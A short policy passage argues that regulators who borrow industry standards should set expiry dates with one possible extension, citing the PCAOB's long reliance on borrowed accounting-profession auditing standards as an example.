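If a regulator did have to borrow an industry standard, it could set an expiry date. It would then have to replace the text or publicly justify keeping it. The law could allow one short extension to reduce the risk that companies lose a workable standard before a better one is ready. A three-year limit would have made the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) replace or defend the basic standards it borrowed from the accounting profession in 2006, 18 years before it adopted its own.
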